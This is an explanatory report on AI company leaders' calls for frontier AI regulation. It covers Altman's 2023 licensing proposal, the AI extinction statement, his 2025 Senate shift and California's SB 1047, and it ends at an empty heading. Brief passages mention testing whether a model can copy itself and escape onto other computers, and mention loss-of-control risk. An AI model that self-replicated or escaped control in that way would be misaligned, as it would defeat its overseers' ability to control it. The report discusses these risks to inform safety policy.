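# AI company leaders' calls for controls on frontier AI, and how the public debate receives them

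## What frontier AI is and which controls have been asked for

Since 2023, the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have repeatedly asked governments to control the development of those systems. Some wanted tests, at least one wanted a licensing agency, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. A call for controls is a company leader's public request that government or industry limit, test or slow the most advanced AI work. These calls confuse people, partly because people use the same few words for very different requests.

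### Frontier AI and everyday AI tools

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. The usage owes much to *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for an international summit on AI safety in 2023. Its definition covers models that can do many kinds of work and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. It excludes powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The standard rises as models improve, so GPT-4, the standard example in 2023, would fall far short of it now.

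Legislators need a fixed threshold, so they have mostly used the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law also singles out "large" developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, objects that the computation threshold has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration first used it in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will have done so by 2030. Developers can also derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability at a fraction of the computation.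 A leader who asks for rules on "frontier models" may therefore have a handful of companies in mind but get a law that covers hundreds of models and misses a dangerous small one.

Everyday AI tools are products that ordinary people use directly, such as chatbots, search summaries and writing aids. They often run on frontier models, because a few rich organisations build the models and many smaller ones build products on top of them. The difference between everyday tools and frontier AI lies in what people are doing with the model.

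In one case, a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord. The model is finished and sold to the public, and she reads the draft before sending it, so a bad draft wastes ten minutes of her time.

The other is from inside Anthropic in March 2026, when the company polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet announced. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with the model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By May, its models had written more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. People still chose which problems to work on. OpenAI has published a comparable figure. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's AI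 agents now do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do.

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Writers usually add "full" when they mean the end point, where a system designs and builds its successor with no human involvement. A chatbot user sees none of this work. A rule about product releases could delay the next chatbot without affecting the work inside the company, while a rule about internal use could restrict that work without delaying the chatbot. Similarly, Maldonado notes that rules on discrimination or surveillance apply to how people use a system, whereas frontier laws apply to how companies build one.

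### The companies

Five companies come up repeatedly. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and access to the models behind it. Anthropic sells its Claude models, largely to businesses and programmers, and went public in 2026. Its co-founder Jack Clark often speaks for it alongside Amodei. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is led by Demis Hassabis and makes the Gemini models used in Google's search engine, phones and cloud services. Elon Musk's AI company, founded as xAI and now owned by his rocket company SpaceX, makes the Grok chatbot. Meta, led by Mark Zuckerberg, puts an AI assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all its money from advertising.

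Nvidia is also relevant, though it mainly sells chips to the others. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with Musk, Amodei and Zuckerberg among the executives who met President Trump that September.

### Nine controls, from the mildest to the strongest

1. Publishing safety plans. A company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 requires certain developers to post such a plan on their websites, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarised it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had one by late 2025.

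2. Mandatory risk assessment. The law obliges a company to work out how dangerous a model could be. Amodei wants this every time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported.

3. Outside testing. Someone other than the developer examines the model. Britain's AI Security Institute does this, and the UK government (2025) has published an overview of two years of its results.

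4. Embedded evaluators. Outside assessors get employee-like access to a company and check its safety practices from within. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

5. Government power to block a release. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, asks for this where testing finds unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three.

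6. Licensing. A company needs government permission before it trains or releases certain models. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023.

7. Limits on pace. Companies may continue, but more slowly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Amodei's November proposal for a legal waiting period, of 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model may help to improve the next one.

8. A pause. Work above some level stops for a time. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked in March 2023 for at least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

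9. A ban. Work of a certain kind stops with no end date. In October 2025 the same group organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

The ranking is rough, because each control comes in mild and severe versions. A licence that officials grant to every applicant would restrict a company less than a 90-day wait before each new generation of models. Testing varies even more. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, examined one framework that requires an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI. The evaluator could not block a release, though most people who hear "mandatory government testing" probably assume it could. A developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would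 bind only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up.

Under a blocking power, a company may proceed unless the government stops it, while under licensing it must wait for approval. Amodei's June essay sits somewhere between the two. He asks for a power to "block or deter" deployment, but his model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. His November proposal uses the word "license", but for private testing organisations rather than for permission to build AI.

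Controls also differ in when they apply. The power proposed in the June essay covered deployment. By November, Amodei wanted government to be able to stop internal training and internal use as well, which is a much larger request. The reason for it is that if a model can do its most consequential work before any customer sees it, a check at release comes late.

Any control short of government permission can be voluntary or required by law. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for legislation. In November it adopted its own 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants for all companies. Amodei argues for legal requirements because one company that doesn't comply is enough to put the public at risk, however careful the others are.

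### One word for all of them

Most of the misunderstandings in the debate start because people call all of these controls "regulation". Amodei's June essay covers two quite different requests under the heading "Regulation and public safety". In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei's reason was that nobody yet knew which risks would appear, so detailed rules might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. In 2026 he asked for binding tests and a power to block. Someone who knew only that Anthropic supported regulation in both years would have missed this change.

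Someone can consistently oppose regulation and favour audits, provided the audits are not compulsory. Stanton describes Trump as having dismissed calls for regulation, yet in September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

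The word "pause" can cause similar confusion. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause in AI development. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work keeps up, without stopping development. Someone who read only those two pieces could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had reversed its position in under six months.

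### Other terms in the debate

Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It is much more severe than the "catastrophic risk" in most frontier AI laws, which Maldonado defines as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. In June, Amodei made a similar distinction between threats to public safety, for which he thinks aviation-style rules are enough, and a threat to humanity, which might need harsher measures.

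A person's p(doom) is their own estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The phrase began as something of a joke among AI researchers. The number is less exact than it looks, because two people who both say 10% may have different outcomes or periods in mind, and one of them may be assuming that governments do nothing. Amodei thinks the reasoning behind p(doom) is mistaken because it treats the chance of disaster as fixed, when the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

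Regulatory capture occurs when rules end up serving the firms they regulate, for instance by keeping out smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledges that critics have made this charge against Anthropic for years. Its plausibility depends partly on the control. A licence that costs millions to obtain would hurt a start-up more than OpenAI, but a duty that applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue would not affect the start-up.

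In the United States, pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A new federal law can therefore loosen controls while appearing to tighten them. If Congress required companies only to publish safety plans and cancelled state laws that require them to report accidents, companies would have fewer duties than before. Amodei's November essay therefore asks for a federal law that mainly sets minimum requirements, which states may exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this, though he often criticizes Anthropic and considers its safety standards badly inadequate.

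Framing is the choice of which part of a story to put first, which affects how readers understand it. Fortune presented the blog post as a plea for a pause. A day earlier, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) had covered the same post under a headline about a technical forecast. Fortune's version draws attention to what Anthropic wants, while Axios' draws attention to what its AI may soon do. Framing can also work by omission. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) is a fair headline for Amodei's June essay, but it leaves out the four named risks, the outside assessment that must come first, and the safeguards he wanted against political favouritism.

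### Four questions for each call

A precise description of what a leader asked for has to include the control, whether it would be compulsory, and whether it applies to training, internal use or release. For example, "Anthropic wants regulation" is too vague because it leaves out all three.

A company that asks for a control it already follows gives up little. Anthropic seems to give up more by delaying its next model at least six weeks, because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. This suggests that losing engineering time need not hurt shareholders, though one morning's share price is weak evidence either way.

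Far more people see a headline than read a policy essay of several thousand words, and politicians often respond to the version in the news.

Rivals, politicians, critics and campaigners all reply to these calls, but a reply may concern something other than the request. When Stanton sought reactions to Amodei's November principles, Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, predicted that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress enacted. He may well be right, but his prediction doesn't address whether a 60-day wait is a good idea.

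## Sam Altman's licensing proposal and the extinction statement, May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Over the next three months, an open letter asked laboratories to pause, Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate, and a one-sentence statement warned of human extinction from AI. Altman rejected the letter but signed the statement.

### The pause letter of March 2023

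The Future of Life Institute published its call for a six-month pause on 22 March. The institute said companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could reliably control. The pause would have applied only to the largest models, which few companies could afford to build, and not to other AI research. Over 50,000 people signed in less than two months.

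Commentators mostly treated the signatories as a single camp. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of them why they had signed. The two researchers wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses they could find and to nearly all the early signatories at MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories, including retired academics, working researchers, law professors and company heads on five continents.

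Almost none of these people had signed in the hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. A large majority also did not share the letter's apocalyptic vision. They worried about misinformation, people's unhealthy attachment to chatbots, criminals, lost jobs, the environmental cost, and the concentration of power in a few firms.

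They signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted someone to notice. Some interviewees had regulators in mind, including Alan Winfield, who said that regulators, not a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Others were thinking of developers, including Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia, who thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

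Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec approached took part, and signatories with mixed feelings may have been keener to explain themselves than those who agreed with the whole letter. We therefore can't infer from the study how many of the 50,000 feared extinction. But it does show that signing such a letter is poor evidence of what the signatory believes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who was not in the sample, had also signed, and he told the Senate in May that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally".

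### What Altman asked the Senate for

Marcus was sitting next to Altman when he said so, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, appeared with them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the official transcript. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, opened the hearing by playing a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT.

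Altman put his request mildly at first, saying the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was milder still, referring to "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is a much lighter burden, since the developer only has to tell the government about the model.

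Altman's answers became firmer when senators pushed him for detail. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence. He would set safety standards that a model must be tested against before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

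Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear reactors, which nobody in the United States may build without a licence. He asked whether companies would have an incentive to do things right if the agency could put them out of business. Altman agreed that the agency should have that power. On paper, that power was at least as strict as the power to block releases that Amodei asked for in 2026.

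It is harder to say what OpenAI would have given up. The company already tested its models before release, and had spent more than six months doing so for GPT-4. It had brought in outside experts, including the Alignment Research Center, which did a preliminary check of GPT-4's ability to act autonomously. The tests and audits Altman proposed resembled things OpenAI already did by choice, so the real change would have been giving an official the power to refuse a license.

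When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define which models would need a licence, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to build a model, with a threshold that officials could move as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought was harder to define but more accurate. Asked for examples, he suggested a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and a model that could help create new biological agents. Later that year, the Biden administration set a threshold based on computing power.

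Altman wanted lighter rules below the licensing threshold, so that start-ups, academic researchers and open-source developers (who publish their models for anyone to use) could continue their work. He told Senator Peter Welch of Vermont that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few other leading companies. When Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency, Altman mentioned rules that OpenAI could afford but a smaller company could not, and rules that slowed American firms enough for China to overtake them. He also wanted some form of international standard, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought American control over the supply of advanced chips made this less naive than it sounded.

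Of the other witnesses, Marcus also wanted an agency, and would have added a safety review before any wide release, like the one drug makers go through. Montgomery opposed a new agency and said IBM favoured "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI and not for the technology itself. Graham was plainly astonished that she saw no need for an agency to oversee so important a technology.

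Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Other senators doubted that an agency would work. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said agencies usually end up controlled by the firms they regulate, and he preferred to let people sue over harm. Blumenthal said company scientists would outmaneuver even ten new agencies if those agencies lacked money and expertise.

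Hawley also asked whether Altman would join the call for a pause, which Hawley described as a halt to all further AI development. Marcus pointed out that the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he thought "the frame of the letter is wrong". He argued that a pause with a fixed end date leaves everyone unsure what to do when it ends, and he preferred standards that a model must meet. He did think OpenAI might one day find something it did not understand and have to stop.

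### What he left open

Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not imagine a licensing scheme wide enough to cover everything AI does. Altman replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He was not sure how far off that was. Under his proposal, OpenAI could apparently have kept selling its existing products without a licence.

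The example Altman gave Ossoff, a model that can change people's beliefs, makes this less certain. If that ability is enough to require a licence, GPT-4 may already have needed one. Marcus had entered into the record a study suggesting that opinionated language models change their users' views, and Altman had told Hawley that manipulation was among his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. Altman offered to follow up with Ossoff's office on the list of capabilities. Until someone settled that list, the proposal could have covered several existing products or none.

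Altman also said little about who pays when AI does harm. Section 230, a US law, shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Altman did not claim its protection, and he agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility. But when Durbin asked what Congress should learn from Section 230, he said he did not yet know the right answer. When Graham asked whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI, Altman first said the question was beyond his legal expertise, then said he thought they could. When Hawley raised the idea of a new federal right to sue, Altman asked whether people couldn't sue already.

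Altman was even vaguer about copyright. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had songwriters in mind, asked him to commit to not training models on artists' work without their consent. He made no such commitment, but said that creators should have control and should benefit, and that OpenAI was still talking to them about how. He welcomed Blumenthal's idea of a label listing a model's ingredients, then described publishing test results, which would show how a model performs but not what went into it. Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 was trained on.

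These questions carried immediate costs for OpenAI. Altman was most forthcoming about licensing, which would have imposed its costs later, on models that did not exist yet.

Altman also said little about the danger that might justify a licence. Blumenthal quoted his old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested he might have meant the threat to jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. Marcus told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He came closest to discussing extinction when he said his proposed safety tests should focus on Kennedy's scenario, in which people in the AI community use the technology "to kill all of us".

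### OpenAI and the European AI Act

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal recalled that other industries had told him they favoured rules, "but not those rules". He added that he sensed a genuine willingness this time. Five weeks later, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

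The lobbying concerned the EU's draft AI Act, which set strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight for "high risk" systems. OpenAI wanted to keep its general-purpose models out of that category. Three of its staff raised the matter with Commission officials in June 2022, and the company sent a seven-page white paper that September. Most of this happened well before Altman went to the Senate, but the public learned of it afterwards.

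In the white paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high risk by itself, although someone could use it for high-risk purposes. The company asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It wanted exceptions in education and employment, such as for drafting exam questions that a teacher would then check. It also wanted to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess it, which seems the easiest of its requests to defend.

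The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave a new category, "foundation models", lighter duties such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, who reviewed the white paper for TIME. The documents do not establish that OpenAI caused the change. The far larger Google and Microsoft had pressed for the same thing.

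OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft Act at the time. A spokesperson said the Act had evolved substantially since then and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The point about dates is fair, but the spokesperson did not say whether OpenAI had changed its mind about the high-risk category. In May 2023, on a tour of capitals where he spoke of the need for global regulation, Altman had told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

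A company can sincerely want strict rules for powerful future models and light ones for the products it sells now, and OpenAI asked for roughly that in Washington and Brussels. But its reasoning differed between the two. In Washington, Altman wanted the licence to attach to the model, whatever people did with it. In Brussels, OpenAI argued that the danger lay in the use, which is close to what Montgomery told the senators for IBM. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read the white paper as a plea for self-regulation. He said OpenAI boasts of its safety measures but refuses when someone proposes making them the legal minimum.

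### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Commerce Committee. Republicans now controlled the Senate and the White House, and the hearing's title was about winning the AI race. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*., described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential".

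Altman's exchange with Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, drew attention. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." He then moved to other matters, saying that American companies needed competitive rules on training data, as well as infrastructure and chips, and that customers would turn to foreign products if American ones fell behind. He was also nervous about governments setting standards too early.

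Two years earlier, Altman had proposed prior approval, with specific tests that a model must pass "before it can be deployed" and an agency to enforce them. Cruz had loaded the question, and one could argue that Altman was rejecting only a clumsy, European kind of approval, but that defence is weak because he didn't say he still wanted a lighter version.

Altman still supported some rules. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said, "No, I think some policy is good." He told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that rules aimed at the riskiest uses made sense to him. But his support for even modest measures had weakened. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology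 (NIST), a federal agency, to support the development of AI standards. The heads of the chip maker AMD and the data-centre firm CoreWeave said yes, as did Microsoft's president. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

Altman gave Schatz a loose explanation for the change, saying that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that policy could go too far and have very bad consequences. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the new mood in Washington. Either explanation may be true. Altman had already raised the worry about China with Welch in 2023, as one caution attached to his licensing proposal. By 2025 it was his main theme.

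Short accounts of the hearing introduced an error. Lima-Strong summarized Altman as calling it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release, but Cruz had asked about government approval. A law could require companies to test their own models without giving any official a veto, and nobody in that exchange asked Altman about such a law.

### The extinction statement of 30 May 2023

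Two weeks after the first hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..."

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the statement's best-known signatories, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed. The center described them as the two most cited computer scientists. Other signatories included executives from Microsoft and Google, writers of the standard AI textbooks, AI professors from Chinese universities, scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. No leader at Meta signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

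In a short preamble, the center said that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks from AI, and that a succinct statement might overcome this and open up discussion. Brevity also made agreement easier, because a 22-word text contains little to dispute. Vardi had signed the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line of it, but most people will not do that. Altman had told Hawley that the pause letter had the wrong frame. He could sign this statement because it had almost no framing to object to.

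The extinction statement's weakness was that it asked for no specific action. It does not mention licences, tests, a pause or any institution, and it does not say who should act, by when, or how likely extinction is. Researchers who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 50% could both sign it, as could supporters and opponents of licensing. Altman had laid out a fairly detailed plan two weeks earlier, but the statement did not commit him or anyone else to it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place" and compared the effort he wanted to the world's cooperation on nuclear war, but he did not say there what the guardrails should be.

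Headlines shortened the statement further. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) stayed close to it, but Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* changed the meaning. The statement's "alongside" puts AI on the same list of priorities as nuclear war, whereas "on par with" suggests that the dangers are equally great, which the signatories had not said. The center's own press release made a similar change, with a headline about a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (2023), in Entrepreneur, encouraged readers to be afraid before they had read the statement.

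The headlines also differed on who was speaking. The center credited "Top AI Scientists", DW "executives", Engadget "industry leaders" and Entrepreneur "Global Tech Leaders". All of these groups had signed, but someone who read only the three news headlines would have thought the warning came from the companies. None of the four headlines included "global priority", the statement's only call for action, though Engadget put the phrase in the line underneath. Four headlines are too few to describe the coverage as a whole.

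### What reporters and senators remembered

In the first weeks, the press reported the extinction statement more completely than Altman's testimony. DW, Engadget and Entrepreneur each printed the entire statement, so readers saw exactly what the signatories had agreed to. The testimony ran nearly three hours, too long to print in full, and coverage emphasized different parts of it. TIME captioned a video of the hearing with the licensing agency. GeekWire (2023) led with Altman's call for "incredible scrutiny" of the biggest AI companies, including his own. CNN (2023) covered his remarks about jobs and described him as having become a face for the new AI products. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, put elections and company liability in its headline, the two subjects on which Hawley had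 pressed the witnesses hardest.

Two years later, reporters brought up the licensing proposal rather than the extinction statement. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) opened with the proposal, which it said had "made waves", and contrasted it with the word "disastrous". Lima-Strong likewise noted how openly Altman had embraced regulation at the 2023 hearing. Another Senate appearance was bound to remind people of the earlier one, so this coverage doesn't clearly show which appeal people remembered better. But the licensing proposal was also specific enough for reporters to see that Altman now opposed what he had asked for. Nothing he told the Commerce Committee contradicted the extinction statement, because a person can believe that AI might end humanity and still oppose every specific rule.

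At the later hearing, the senators had either forgotten the 2023 support for licensing or chose not to mention it. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he had worried about "Terminator and Skynet" but could sleep better with these witnesses in charge. Cruz asked Altman about prior approval without mentioning that Altman had once recommended it. Schatz told Altman that he didn't think anyone, even on the Democratic side, was proposing European-style approval before release. In May 2023 Graham, a Republican, and Welch, who sits with the Democrats, had both told Altman that they wanted a licence for AI.

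## California's frontier AI bills, 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, nine months after Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill containing several of the safety measures Altman had described. Wiener is a Democrat who represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A milder successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. With these bills, company leaders who had supported regulation in general had to take a position on specific rules.

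### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a version made by training a covered model further ("fine-tuning" it), if that training used enough operations and cost more than $10 million. Like Altman's licensing plan, the bill concerned only future models.

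The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". It defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale by an AI system acting with little supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

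Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and publish a safety and security protocol, with trade secrets removed. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies that rent out computing power had to check the identity of any customer buying enough to train a covered model.

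The liability rules used "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. If the attorney general sued, the court would consider how good the company's protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols. The state could collect a fine only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages, which the bill did not cap.

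Opponents called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch". A developer had to be able to stop training a covered model promptly, and to stop every copy under its control. It also had to write down in advance when it would do so, and to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded to their own computers.

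SB 1047 was weaker than Altman's 2023 proposal in one important way, because it did not require an official to approve a model before release. The developer judged the risk itself, and the state could go to court if it disagreed. But the bill was much more definite about who should pay when AI does harm, a subject on which Altman had said little.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote, to oppose the bill (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but wanted the federal government to regulate it. He argued that biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

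Wiener replied, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, that the letter did not criticize a single provision. That was nearly true. Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board, but did not dispute any duty the bill placed on developers. The warning about departures was also weak, because the bill would have applied to companies doing business in California wherever their offices were.

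Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with what Altman had told the Senate. As the federal alternative, Kwon cited President Biden's executive order on AI, voluntary commitments to the White House, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. He said one bill backed the government's AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and the third funded AI education. On that description, however, none of the bills would have required OpenAI to test a model or answer for the results.

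Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, accused Altman of hypocrisy in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). They wrote that he had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They added that OpenAI had already voluntarily committed to most of the bill's requirements, and that the main difference was that the public could hold it to them under the bill. Both men had resigned because they no longer trusted the company, so they were not neutral, but the comparison with the commitments does not depend on their motives. OpenAI told Business Insider that they had mischaracterized its position, and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter.

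Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Google told legislators that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta, which publishes its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, feared that developers would stop releasing models this way if they were held responsible for what others did with them. Rob Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, also objected that there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests the bill called for, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta said that it shared Wiener's goals, but its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times for *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley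 fears* (2024) that SB 1047 was "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

People without Meta's obvious commercial interest shared its worry about open models. Mozilla (2024), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wrote to legislators about it with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which both support open AI development. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute still opposed the bill after Wiener amended it, saying the changes did little for universities and open-source communities. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and investor, had a more basic objection, telling KQED for *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that the state should regulate concrete risks from particular uses of AI rather than hypothetical risks from the technology itself.

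The final text's definition of a modified copy was also flawed. It mentions fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million but, read literally, leaves out cheaper fine-tuning, the kind most people who download a model can afford. It is therefore unclear how far Meta would have been responsible for an ordinary user's altered version of Llama. OpenAI did not raise this in its August letter, and neither did Anthropic.

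Some opponents described the bill inaccurately. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter, circulated by the investor Y Combinator, which claimed that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The Markup traced this claim to a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about testing. Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one in August. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still asked Newsom to veto the bill, complaining of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability", although by then it judged developers on whether they had taken reasonable care.

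### Musk and Anthropic

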